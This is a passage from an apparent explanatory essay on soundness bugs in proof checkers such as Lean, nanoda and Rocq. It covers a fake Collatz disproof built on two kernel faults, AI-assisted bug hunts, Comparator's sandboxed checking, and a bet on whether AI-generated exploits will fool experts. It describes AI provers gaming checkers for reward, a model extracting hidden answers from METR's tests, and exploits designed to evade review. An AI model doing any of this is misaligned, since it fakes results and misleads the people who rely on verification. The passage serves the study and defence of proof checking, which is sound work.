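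A proof in Lean is a value whose type is the proposition it proves, so one unchecked expression can be enough to break the whole system. If a kernel can be made to treat one type as another, it may accept something that anyone can construct, such as a number, as a proof of `False`. Brossard therefore classes the fault as a "type confusion".

Typing a definition of `Box` with a bad label into a Lean file could not have caused this. The elaborator checks the type of every argument as it translates the definition, so it would have reported an error and sent nothing to the kernel. A metaprogram can skip the elaborator by building the definition itself and passing it directly to the kernel.

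The front end therefore already made the check that was missing from the kernel. This helps explain how the fault could go unnoticed, since no ordinary proof, correct or incorrect, would have revealed it. It also means that an existing library of ordinary proofs can't have used the fault by accident. Brossard was more worried that somebody would use it on purpose, by putting the metaprogram in a malicious package that other people's projects might import.

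The bug behind the Collatz disproof was more serious than the kernel bug that Lean's developers had fixed on 22 July, though both required a metaprogram. For proofs that may be dishonest, the developers recommend a tool called comparator, which exports the finished terms and checks them separately from the code that made them. According to Lean's note on version 4.33.0, some kernel bugs work only if the metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, so those bugs don't affect comparator. The Collatz bug survives the export because the bad expression is part of the exported definition. Users of comparator were protected from it only if they also ran a separate kernel that had no fault of its own.

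### Why nanoda accepted the same file

The main separate kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did check arguments like the 7 in `Tagged Box 7`. Yet a version about a week old also accepted Kumar's file, because of an unrelated bug in how it checked projections.

A structure is a type whose values are records with a fixed set of fields, and a projection is an expression that reads one of those fields. If a `Point` has an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate, a projection can read the x-coordinate of a point p. In a proof term, the projection contains the name of the structure (`Point`), the field's index and the value to read from (p). A kernel has to check that p is a `Point`. The old nanoda didn't compare the name in the projection with the type of the value, so it could accept a projection marked `Point` that read from a date.

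Kumar's file put a projection of this kind, marked with one structure but reading from another, in the position that Lean's kernel didn't check. Each kernel lacked the check that the other one had:

| Kernel | Checks phantom arguments? | Checks the structure name in projections? | Kumar's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean before the fix of 28 July | No | Yes | Accepted |
| nanoda before its fix | Yes | No | Accepted |
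| Both after their fixes | Yes | Yes | Rejected |

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. That was a few days before Kumar published his repository, so anyone who tried the disproof on an up-to-date nanoda should have seen it fail. Lean's note on version 4.32.2 therefore advises anyone checking untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

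A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its code for inductive types is a port of Lean's. The test derived from Kumar's file now has published results for 19 programs. Fifteen reject it, including current versions of Lean, nanoda and lean4lean. Two give no verdict. The two that accept it are an older version of Lean (4.28.0) and a program that reads the file without checking it.

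### Who found the bug, and how

Accounts of the disproof's origin differ. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated theorem proving, counts the disproof among "invalid AI-generated proofs" that Lean certified. That wording suggests that an AI system tried to settle the conjecture and ended up exploiting the kernel. A formal-methods researcher said in an online discussion that Kumar found the bug and used it, tongue in cheek, to help launch his own company, which uses Candle. The same researcher has bet that a false AI-generated proof will get past Lean experts within a year.

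The official credits don't settle who discovered the bug. Lean's developers say that Kumar discovered it and Gopinathan reported it, while Brossard credits Gopinathan with the discovery and Kumar with the exploit. If Kumar had already discovered the bug when he published the disproof, he presumably knew that the disproof was false. Otherwise, he may have published an AI system's work without knowing why Lean accepted it.

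The nanoda part of the exploit suggests that a person or model was trying to get past both kernels. The postmortem says that the proof "was built so that" the old nanoda accepted the expression that Lean's kernel didn't inspect. Lean's test describes the projection as "merely the payload", so a file aimed only at Lean could presumably have used a different bad expression. A model that stumbled on Lean's bug while working on the conjecture would have had no reason to choose an expression that also fooled nanoda, unless its task included passing nanoda.

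On the other hand, Kumar probably didn't work out the whole exploit himself. According to the postmortem, he believed it was a coincidence that the exploit came so close in time to the nanoda report, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report. What the model had seen wouldn't matter if he had devised the nanoda part on his own. Most likely, Kumar and a model worked on the exploit together, though this doesn't establish what he asked the model to do.

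The exploit is more impressive if the model hadn't seen the report, because it then found a bug in each of two kernels and combined them in one file. If it had seen the report, it needed to discover only one new bug. The report was only days old and very unlikely to have been in the model's training data, so the model could probably have seen it only by finding it online or in nanoda's repository.

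Breitner suggested another explanation for the timing, which is that models strong enough to find this bug had become available. People using them would then tend to find such bugs independently at about the same time. The best evidence for this is the kernel bug fixed on 22 July. Lean's note on version 4.32.1 credits its discovery to Patrick Hulin "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol", a model that METR had tested the month before. That bug involved neither phantom parameters nor projections, and the developers fixed it before the Collatz disproof appeared.

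Later discoveries are weaker evidence for Breitner's hypothesis, because stronger models and the publicity, which gave people a new reason to look, could both have contributed to them. The release notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust. One fixed a separate soundness bug by stopping users from giving their own definitions names that clash with the auxiliary types the kernel makes for nesting. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI had found with AI testing.

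### An exploit without a known reward

The Collatz disproof is strong evidence that proof kernels have exploitable faults, but much weaker evidence that optimizing a prover leads it to those faults. No published account describes a training run that rewarded the model for getting proofs past Lean's kernel. It also isn't known whether the model made many attempts and kept the ones that came closest, or worked largely from the kernels' source code.

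Blind search is an unlikely explanation, because the file needed several unusual features at once. It had to define a nested type with a phantom parameter, fill that parameter with a badly typed expression that suited nanoda's bug, and deliver the definition through a metaprogram. None of these would have earned credit alone. A nested type with a valid phantom argument is legal and proves nothing unusual, while a badly typed expression almost anywhere else makes the kernel reject the file. Sims's swimmers, by contrast, could gain a little speed from each slightly faster twitch.

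The exploit also used a hash collision, which Brossard describes as "carefully engineered". A hash is a fixed-length number that a program calculates from an expression so that it can compare expressions quickly, and two different expressions occasionally get the same one. With a 32-bit hash, two unrelated expressions match by chance about once in 4.3 billion comparisons. But someone who deliberately generates expressions and compares them all with one another has an even chance of finding a match after generating about 77,000 expressions. Needing a collision is therefore only a minor obstacle for a person or model that deliberately looks for one, though it is a serious obstacle for a search that doesn't.

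Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as predicting that this will "keep happening" and saying that AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs. The Collatz file supports the second claim, which is about what models can do, but it doesn't show how often a model would exploit a bug when nobody had asked it to look for one.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is more relevant to that question because its training did reward accepted proofs, but its faulty proofs never reached the kernel. So neither case shows a prover learning to exploit a kernel bug because training rewarded it.

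People quickly scrutinized the false disproof because it claimed to settle a famous problem, and Gopinathan isolated the bug within three days of Kumar publishing the file. The researcher who described the disproof as a publicity stunt says that anyone who reviewed it, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

A record of Kumar's instructions to the model would make the case much easier to interpret. If he asked it to find bugs in the two kernels, the disproof was the result of a security test. If he asked it only to settle the conjecture and get the answer past both checkers, the model chose to exploit the kernels' bugs on its own, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden answers from METR's tests.

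## Searches for checker bugs with language models

In March 2026, four months before Kumar published his disproof, Tristan Stérin ran a search whose purpose isn't in doubt. He asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to find proofs of `False` in several proof checkers, gave it lists of past bugs and tips from experts, and used about 72 hours of compute. The search produced ten:

| Checker | Proofs of `False` |
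|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

A search like this measures how many faults a model can find when asked, so it doesn't show how often a prover would come across one unprompted. But the inference from simulators to proof checkers requires only faults that a search can find, and Stérin's search found some in three of these four checkers.

The totals are a poor guide to which checker is safest. Stérin's main caveat was that the tips for Rocq were more precise, so the model had a better idea of where to look. Rocq's kernel also checks that recursive functions terminate, a difficult job that Lean leaves to its elaborator. Without this check, a function that calls itself forever could be used to prove anything. Rocq's guard checker prevents this by accepting a recursive function only if each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the original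 argument.

VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher Order Argument* credits Stérin and Brossard with finding a fault in Rocq's guard checker, probably one of the seven. A recursive function could pass itself to a second recursive function, and the checker didn't follow the second function's calls, which could use an argument that wasn't smaller. This allowed a type equal to its own negation, and so a proof of `False`. Rocq 9.2.0 contains the fix.

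The search found a fault in lean4lean but none in the official kernel. This is odd because lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs, according to *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers. Presumably lean4lean's developers introduced the fault when they translated the code, or it is in a part that the official kernel doesn't have.

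### What people had found before

Rocq's developers, who called the system Coq until 2025, keep a public list of its serious bugs in *critical-bugs.md*. The edition for Coq 8.20 has 56 entries covering about 20 years of releases, back to version 8.0, or nearly three entries a year.

People usually put the rate at about one soundness bug a year. The list's higher count can be consistent with that rate because the list covers more than the core logic. Nineteen of the fixed entries concern the machinery that evaluates large computations quickly. In one of these, translating names into another programming language could make `True` and `False` the same thing. Other entries concern library axioms that contradict each other, or a command that fails to report an unsafe setting. Twenty-one of the fixed entries are faults in the rules for typing, modules, universes and projections, which is about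 one a year.

At that rate, Stérin's seven proofs of `False` equal seven years of discoveries. But the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage, because the list doesn't record how many hours anyone spent looking. Several entries name the same few developers, who may have found the faults while doing other work. The model also benefited from past discoveries. Five of the 56 entries involve the guard checker, so anyone who read the list would know to look there.

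The list also shows that faults can last for years. On 23 May 2006 a developer added a feature that let some data types work in several universes, and it introduced two faults. The developers fixed one in October 2011 and the other in January 2014. A fault in the module system probably dates from version 7.4 in 2003, and it lasted until version 8.15.1 in 2022. Years without a new report are therefore weak evidence that few faults remain.

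Isabelle has also accepted contradictions. Its creator, Lawrence Paulson, has surveyed soundness bugs in it and other systems. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a well-known contradiction in Isabelle in 2015. They declared a type T containing the values "true" and c, and then defined c to mean that T has two different values. If c is true, T has only one value, so c is false. If c is false, T has two, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions but missed those that ran through a type. Someone can produce this contradiction just by thinking of the right definition, without a metaprogram or a sizable search.

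### Lean from July to September 2026

Issue 14484, the kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, arose because Lean's developers had written a check but not applied it everywhere. When a proof contains the step "assume h proves P", the kernel creates a temporary name h that has meaning only in that part of the proof. A finished declaration must not contain such a name. The kernel checked for such names in definitions and theorems, but not in opaque declarations, which are definitions that later proofs can't unfold.

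A cache did the rest. OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), a record in a database of software vulnerabilities, explains that the kernel remembered the type of a temporary name even after the name had gone out of use. If that type was `False`, a declaration consisting only of the leftover name could pass, because the kernel looked up its type before asking whether the name still existed. Exporting the declaration defeats the trick. The exported file contains the finished terms but not the first kernel's memory, so a kernel that starts afresh has no cached answer to find. (OSV gives 4.32.2 as the first repaired version, but Lean's own notes put the fix in 4.32.1.)

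The twelve kernel changes in version 4.33.0 included this repair and the one for the Collatz bug (issue 14576). Lean's developers class five of the twelve as fixes for soundness bugs and a sixth as a possible one. Most of the others add precautions. One of the five fixed a bug involving propositions, which Lean puts in their own universe, `Prop`, with rules that would be unsafe for ordinary data. The kernel had failed to recognise that some universe-level expressions could turn out to mean `Prop`.

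Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the fixes, released on 14 September. All three proofs require a deliberately constructed input, not ordinary source code.

One of them exploited the way the kernel recorded which expressions were equal. The kernel's equality test can find that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to find that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated all members of a group as equal. Whether it treated A and C as equal therefore depended on which other pairs it had compared earlier.

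This caused trouble when the kernel built a recursor, the rule for defining functions and proving theorems by working through the values of a data type. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that, for one carefully chosen type, the same comparison could succeed at one stage of the construction and fail at the next. The finished recursor then took an argument that its computation rule never supplied, which led to a contradiction. As in the Collatz file, triggering the bug required hash collisions, but here they had to occur at one stage and not the other.

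An OpenAI agent later produced two different exploits from the issue that described this fault. Finding the fault is a separate task from turning it into a proof of `False`, and the issue had already described most of what the agent needed to find.

Another of Selsam's faults also involved propositions. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if someone could read stored data out of a proof, two equal proofs could yield different data, a contradiction. The kernel forbids reading data out of proofs, but to enforce this it has to recognise that a value is a proof. When it couldn't determine what kind of type the value had, it should have rejected the term. Instead it treated the type as not being a proposition and allowed the data to be read. The developers had to fix the check in two places because another part of the kernel contained a copy of it. The old nanoda also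 accepted the bogus proof.

The last of the three bugs was in the runtime, which sits beneath the kernel and manages memory for programs written in Lean. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when none are left. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a crafted input could create so many references that the 32-bit counter wrapped around, much as the braking force did in Feldt's aircraft simulator. The runtime could then free an object that the official kernel was still using, and Selsam's report extended this into a proof of `False`. Lean's counters now stay at an extreme value instead of wrapping around.

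The table groups the confirmed soundness bugs in these releases by faulty component. "Survives export" means that Lean's official kernel would still accept the bad proof when run through comparator.

| What was wrong | Component | Repaired in | Survives export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check for leftover names in opaque declarations (14484) | Kernel | 4.32.1 | No |
| No check of phantom arguments (14576) | Kernel | 4.32.2 | Yes |
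| Failure to recognise levels that may mean `Prop` | Kernel | 4.33.0 | Yes |
| Clash with names the kernel makes for nested types | Kernel | 4.33.0 | No |
| Fault in how modules work together | Module system | 4.33.0 | No |
| Equality depends on earlier comparisons | Kernel | 4.34.0 | Yes |
| Undecided types treated as ordinary data | Kernel | 4.34.0 | Yes |
| Reference counter wraps round | Runtime | 4.34.0 | Not stated |

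Four of the six kernel faults survive export, so checking a proof in a clean process would have stopped only two of them. The faults also cluster, with two coming from nested data types and two from failures to recognise a proposition. The last two were repaired a month apart. Somebody who had studied the August repairs would have known where to look in September, just as a reader of Rocq's list would have known about the guard checker.

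### Faults outside the kernel

Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found their bug while trying out a new code-review procedure with GPT-5.6; they weren't specifically looking for proofs of `False`. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the bug, which was in the function that extracts part of a string. For one byte at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

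Lean can establish a fact by evaluating an expression in the kernel, or by running compiled machine code and accepting the result. The researchers used both methods to check whether the same piece of text was empty. The kernel found that it was, but the compiled code found that it wasn't, and they used this contradiction to derive a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor displayed the check marks that normally indicate success.

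The kernel had behaved correctly. A proof that relies on compiled code has to add an axiom that the computation's result is true, and Lean lists this axiom when a user asks what the theorem depends on. The axiom would also appear in an exported proof. So the fault wouldn't fool anyone who allowed only Lean's standard axioms, but a reward script that checked only for error messages could have accepted the proof, much as DeepSeek's checking program accepted theorems that didn't exist.

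All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. A developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and Lean's developers merged it about 90 minutes after that. Making the definition and the compiled code agree took five days.

Fuzzing, an older search technique, had already found a memory fault in Lean's runtime in April 2026. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs and watches for crashes. According to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, a request to read an enormous number of bytes from a file made Lean allocate a 23-byte buffer and then write past its end. Crashes are easy for a fuzzer to detect, but a kernel that wrongly accepts a proof doesn't crash, so a fuzzer would need some other way to tell that the answer was wrong.

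Lean also depends on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Lean 4.34.0 does not build with GMP releases older than 6.3.0. Bugs in those releases could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, even if Lean's own kernel were correct.

### How many faults remain?

Ecologists sometimes estimate how many fish are left in a pond by comparing successive catches. The same reasoning can be tried on Lean's bugs. Suppose there are N faults at the start and each round of searching finds the same fraction p of those that remain. The numbers found in two rounds are then

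n₁ = pN

n₂ = p(N − n₁) = (1 − p)n₁

and solving for N gives

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If the five soundness bugs in the notes for version 4.33.0 count as one round and Selsam's three as the next, the formula gives N = 25/2, or 12.5. The two rounds found eight of these, so four or five remain. But one discovery more or less would change the estimate greatly. If Selsam had found four bugs, N would be 25 and 16 would remain. If he had found two, N would be about 8.3 and only about one would remain.

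The formula also wrongly assumes that the searches were equal, and it's hard to say whether this makes its estimate too high or too low. OpenAI's internal models may have been better at this work than whatever people used in July. If so, the September total is high because the search was better, and the formula overestimates what remains. But it leaves out any faults that are too hard for current models to find. The counts support little beyond the conclusion that findable faults hadn't run out by September.

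Deciding what to count as a soundness bug takes some judgement. In January 2026, before any of these searches, Hanson (2026) posted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that used a metaprogram to pass the kernel a malformed whole number. He wasn't sure whether to call it a soundness bug, because it worked by deliberately sending the kernel a declaration that Lean's front end wouldn't have produced. Excluding bugs for that reason would remove most of the table above.

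In March 2026, the same month as Stérin's search, Leonardo de Moura claimed that kernels converge toward correctness. There is a good case for this, because a kernel is small, the logic it implements changes little, and a repaired fault normally stays repaired. Stérin found no bugs in Lean's official kernel, which seemed consistent with the claim.

That zero was misleading, because the search missed at least one existing fault and probably several. Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by the Collatz bug, so that fault was present while Claude Opus 4.6 was searching. Version 4.28.0, six monthly releases before the repair, also fails the test for the equality cache fault, so that fault was in the kernel by about March as well.

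The later finds don't refute de Moura's claim. If the faults were old, each repair left fewer in the kernel, even as people reported them faster. His later prediction that AI systems would keep finding exploits is consistent with this, since a program can improve steadily and still have many bugs. The summer's finds did show that the kernel was further from correct in March than its record suggested. The claim would be harder to defend if new faults kept arriving with new code, as two did in Rocq in May 2006.

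Some of Lean's recent changes could speed up convergence because they catch whole families of faults. The kernel now type-checks the recursors it generates and checks that each computation rule produces a result of the right type. A recursor that expects an argument its rule doesn't supply should fail this check, whatever bug produced it.

Steady convergence is harder to see in Rocq. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another guard-checker fault, credited to Yann Leray and Brossard, that was still present in the version that repaired Stérin's. The guard checker relies on a record of which parts of a value count as smaller, and it didn't recheck that record after a proof replaced one type with another that is provably equal.

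Rocq 9.2.0 also had a fault in its universe checks. A user can turn these off inside a module, and Rocq should turn them back on when the module ends. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* explains that Rocq restored the main setting but not the copy the kernel used. Rocq then reported that the checks were on while accepting terms that violated them, and a known paradox gave a proof of `False` without axioms or plugins. Several older entries on Rocq's list also involve unsafe settings that stay on longer than intended or go unreported.

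On 28 November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena was testing version 4.35.0 of Lean's official kernel, which rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena's collection, including the Collatz file and the recursor with the missing argument. Such tests are useful for showing that a known bug hasn't returned, but the developers could write those two tests only after somebody had found the bugs.

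## Which inputs can reach a checker's bugs

A simulated creature with eight joints needs eight numbers from its controller at each time step, and any eight within the permitted range produce some movement and a score. Changing one number by a hundredth usually changes the movement slightly, although it can sometimes decide whether two body parts collide. Because similar inputs usually produce similar movements, Sims's creatures could gradually exploit errors in Euler integration.

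Lean's kernel takes trees of symbols as input. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists ten kinds of node, including variables, references to earlier definitions, functions, applications of a function to an argument, projections and literal numbers. Lean itself has an eleventh kind that only attaches metadata. Trees are easy to write with so few kinds of node, but nearly all of them break a typing rule.

### One proof and its neighbours

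This theorem chains two implications together:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (f : p → q) (g : q → r) (x : p) : r :=
  g (f x)
```

Here f turns a proof of p into a proof of q, g turns a proof of q into a proof of r, and x is a proof of p. The last line applies f to x and then g to the result. Changing one letter in that line has these effects:

| Last line | Kernel's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
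| `g (f x)` | Accepted | It proves r |
| `f (f x)` | Rejected | The outer f needs a proof of p and gets a proof of q |
| `g (g x)` | Rejected | The inner g needs a proof of q and gets a proof of p |
| `g (f g)` | Rejected | f needs a proof of p and gets an implication |

Each of the line's three places could hold any of six names (p, q, r, f, g and x), which makes 216 possible lines. Only one is correct. The first two places must hold f or g, because the other names aren't functions. The inner function can't be g, because g needs a proof of q and none of the six names is one, so the inner part must be `f x`. That proves q, and only g can use a proof of q, so the outer function must be g. The kernel rejects all 15 lines that differ from the correct one in a single place, and doesn't score any of them as nearly right. A proof with ten independent pieces like this, filled in at random, would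 be correct about once in 2 × 10²³ attempts.

A strict kernel can still have bugs. A kernel that never checked whether an argument suits the function it is given to would accept 12 of the 216 lines, 11 of them wrong. A fault that easy to trigger probably wouldn't last long, because bugs in Lean's own tactics sometimes send the kernel bad terms. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) mentions a bug in `grind`, an automated tactic, that in one case led to a proof the kernel rejected. The next version fixed another bug of this kind. Such accidents test the kernel's everyday checks, so the faults that remain are mostly ones that neither ordinary proofs nor faulty tactics trigger.

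Random testing has the same difficulty. The fuzzer in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* found its memory fault while testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. A program that reads compressed data must handle any string of bytes. But if a fuzzer randomly altered exported proofs, nearly all the altered proofs would fail an early check and never reach the kernel's more obscure code.

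### Billions of references and a double coincidence

Some bugs are triggered only in rare conditions. One of the faults that Lean's developers repaired in September 2026 was an overflow of the runtime's 32-bit reference counter. If half of the counter's range is reserved for negative numbers, as is common, it overflows after 2³¹ references, or about 2.1 billion. At 8 bytes each, these take up about 17 gigabytes, which would explain why the exploit needed 18 gigabytes of free memory.

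No ordinary proof refers to one object two billion times. But the input doesn't have to be enormous, because the kernel can do arithmetic. The number 2 to the power 2³⁰ takes a few nodes to write but 128 megabytes to store. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes a new limit of this size on the numbers the kernel computes, so a short proof can't make it compute one that fills many gigabytes.

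The other fault made the answer to an equality test depend on earlier comparisons. The kernel consulted its record of past comparisons only if two expressions had the same hash. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, the test file's constants and padding make the hashes match for two of the temporary variables the kernel creates while building a recursor, but not for a later one. If the two matches are independent and the hash has 32 bits, both would happen by chance about once in 2⁶⁴ (18 billion billion) attempts.

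Like a correct proof, this exploit failed when one symbol changed. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* uses the same fault to read stored data out of a proof, which the kernel is supposed to forbid. The affected kernels rejected the file as soon as the hashes stopped matching.

A rare trigger can make a bug seem harder to reach than it is, because the bug may have other triggers. Another test in the Arena causes the same forbidden reading of data without using the record of comparisons, so it doesn't depend on a coincidence. An estimate of the danger based only on the first file would have been far too low.

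### Searching with the source code open

These odds apply to a search made without any knowledge of the target. Lean's source code is public, so a language model may have read it in training or may be able to open it while working. The code shows which names the kernel gives its temporary variables, which is the information needed to arrange the matching hashes. A model that deliberately looked for a collision using those names would have an even chance of finding a pair that matches in both places after generating about five billion expressions, which is a manageable amount of computing.

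Bug reports also help such a search advance in something like gradual steps, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. Hanson worked out his malformed-number proof of Fermat's Last Theorem partly by thinking about easier examples, which relied on a weakness that Lean's users already knew about: disagreements between compiled code and its logical definition. He reasoned his way from a familiar trick to an unfamiliar one without needing feedback from the kernel on whether he was getting closer. Models can reason in this way too, and the Arena now publishes worked explanations of several kernel exploits that they can learn from.

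The exploits needn't be long. The exported test that Lean's developers made from the Collatz disproof is 59 kilobytes, and the one for the equality fault is 290 kilobytes. A language model can write a program that generates a file of that size, but it has to know what to put in the file. That knowledge improves its odds of reaching a bug far more than extra attempts do.

It also matters whether the model has any incentive to use what it has learned. A prover trained to finish ordinary proofs may never produce a hash collision, even if its training data described them, just as most programmers know that memory errors can be exploited but never try to exploit one.

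### What the prover is allowed to write

Developers can limit which of a checker's bugs a prover can reach by restricting what the prover submits. In the narrowest arrangement, a program supplies the theorem's statement and the prover supplies only a list of tactics. The prover can't declare a new data type or send anything to the kernel directly, so it can't build most of the objects described above. The program also has to ban tactics that run code written inside the proof, since the prover could use them to run metaprograms. The restriction hampers serious mathematics, because long proofs need new definitions, supporting theorems and sometimes new tactics.

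Letting the model write whole files removes that drawback but allows metaprograms, which can bypass the elaborator or alter other files on the computer. If the kernel runs in the same process, they can also tamper with its memory.

Comparator also allows whole files but restricts what comes out of them. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in an index of Lean packages, describes the procedure. The user writes a trusted "challenge" file that states the theorem, and whoever claims to have proved it supplies a "solution" file. Comparator then does the following:

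1. It builds the challenge inside a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can do to the computer, and exports the result as text.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel, outside the sandbox.

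Any metaprogram in the solution has stopped running by step 5. The kernel receives only a list of declarations and terms, which can't execute code. Comparator also avoids loading the compiled files that Lean normally produces, because Lean copies them straight into memory and follows their pointers without checking where they lead.

This protection works only if the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox is secure, and the kernel is correct. The user must also not have compiled the solution beforehand, because its code could have rewritten the challenge to state an easier theorem.

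Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, reported that his file containing a malformed number passed SafeVerify and lean4checker, but not Comparator. The kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory answers when comparing the malformed number with another number. SafeVerify and lean4checker read compiled files, which preserved the malformed number. The text export turned it into an ordinary number, so the proof no longer worked.

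Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, explained in the same discussion that the kernel assumes its input was built by Lean's normal constructors and doesn't check this, to save time. He expected that other malformed objects could also fool it, such as an expression with a forged hash. Someone able to forge hashes wouldn't need to search for a collision. SafeVerify's maintainer released a fix for Hanson's case within six hours, but Reservoir still carries a warning that the tool doesn't detect attacks that run code during compilation and change files.

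The table shows which known faults a dishonest or over-optimized prover could have used under each arrangement. The last column applies when Comparator uses only Lean's official kernel.

| Fault | Tactics only | Whole file, same process | Whole file through Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that Lean didn't report (DeepSeek) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malformed number | No | Yes | No |
| Leftover temporary name | No | Yes | No |
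| Unchecked phantom argument (Collatz) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equality dependent on earlier comparisons | No | Yes | Yes |

A prover limited to tactics could reach only one fault in the table, which is also the only one that a prover is known to have used in its published results. Comparator would have caught it because the theorem didn't exist.

### A $256 wager

Max von Hippel, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software), has bet against his co-author Thomas on whether an AI-generated exploit will get past Lean experts. Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living. The stake is $256, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice. Von Hippel wins if all of the following happen:

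- Within a year of the bet's announcement, someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof.
- People discuss it on a forum such as the Lean community's chat site, for example because it claims an important result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it.
- It nevertheless takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed.
- The flaw is a subtle misstatement of the theorem, or a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, "construed broadly".
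- The proof passes Comparator.

Von Hippel expects a great deal of reinforcement learning to use Lean, because AI companies have a financial interest in tasks whose answers a machine can check, and he considers theorem proving the best of these. In his experience, reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He suspects this may already have happened, because he doesn't know whether OpenAI found its soundness bugs deliberately or came across some of them when a model cheated in training. He also expects the cheating to get past reviewers, because models are improving quickly and code can be deliberately made very hard to read.

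Thomas agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects some capable model to cheat, but he thinks Lean's experts will catch the cheating within the time allowed. If a proof passes Comparator because of a kernel bug, the whole exploit has to be in the exported file. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the attacker's code, and examine it for as long as they like.

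He adds that exploits tend to break when examined in a different way. If a user writes out the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, the elaborator reports an error, and trying to inspect it in Lean's editor also produces an error. Metaprograms can run tests like these on every definition in a proof. Code that interferes with Lean's normal behaviour also has to call a few distinctive functions, which a text search can often find.

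### How well the two arguments hold up

Von Hippel's claim about reinforcement learning is stronger than the evidence from Lean supports. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had access to a loophole that would have let it "prove" almost any theorem, but it mostly didn't use it. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far, although that was before models found kernel bugs in 2026. The Lean Language Reference attributes OpenAI's reports to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search.

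He doesn't need cheating to be common, however, because a single published proof would win him the bet. Hard problems also improve his odds. Suppose a prover finds a real proof of some open conjecture once in ten million attempts and an exploit that Comparator accepts once in 100,000. Ten million attempts would then produce about 100 exploits and one real proof. These rates are invented, but even a rare exploit can outnumber real proofs when the problem is hard enough. If the conjecture is false, every accepted proof of it is an exploit or relies on a misstatement of the conjecture.

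The terms also let von Hippel win without a bug in Lean. Comparator checks that a proof matches its challenge, but someone who announces a new result may well have written the challenge too. In an example from Reservoir, the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, with a blank left for the answer. A solver can fill the blank with the Riemann Hypothesis itself and then correctly prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when it is true. Experts would spot that at once, but a mistake deep in an unfamiliar definition could easily take more than 48 hours to find. Thomas admits that his analysis offers little insight into misstatements of this kind. If von Hippel won because of one, his win would be evidence about how people formalize theorems, not about whether optimizers find kernel bugs.

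The narrow channel that Thomas relies on stops code but not bad terms. Four of the six kernel faults repaired between July and September survive export. His point about fragile exploits fits the known cases well, including the file that stopped working once its hashes no longer matched, but no one is reported to have designed those exploits to survive his tests. Writing out the Collatz definition exposes that exploit only because the elaborator has the check that the kernel lacked, so an exploit of a mistake they share would pass.

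Size is another problem. Thomas says it worries him because a language model can easily produce 100 million lines of code. Suppose a proof contains a million definitions, and one in a thousand fails an automated test for an innocent reason, such as Lean displaying it in a form that Lean can't read back. Experts would then have to examine 1,000 definitions by hand, and two days might not be enough.

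Thomas also argues that Lean is finite, which limits the number of places an exploit could be. That is true of the kernel, but the kernel runs on a runtime, an operating system and a chip. The reference-counter fault was in the runtime. Von Hippel mentions Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in memory by repeatedly reading nearby cells, as a reminder that hardware can have faults too.

Both men could be right, because a public proof gets much more scrutiny than the proofs a model produces in training. Thomas's defence begins when experienced people become suspicious, and a claimed solution to a famous problem makes them suspicious immediately. In training, a model may produce thousands of proofs in each round that nobody reads, so an exploit that any expert would recognise could earn a reward every time. Developers could add Thomas's automated tests to the reward, which would remove the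 easy exploits, but the model would still be rewarded for any exploit that also passed those tests.

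## What a yes-or-no reward can teach

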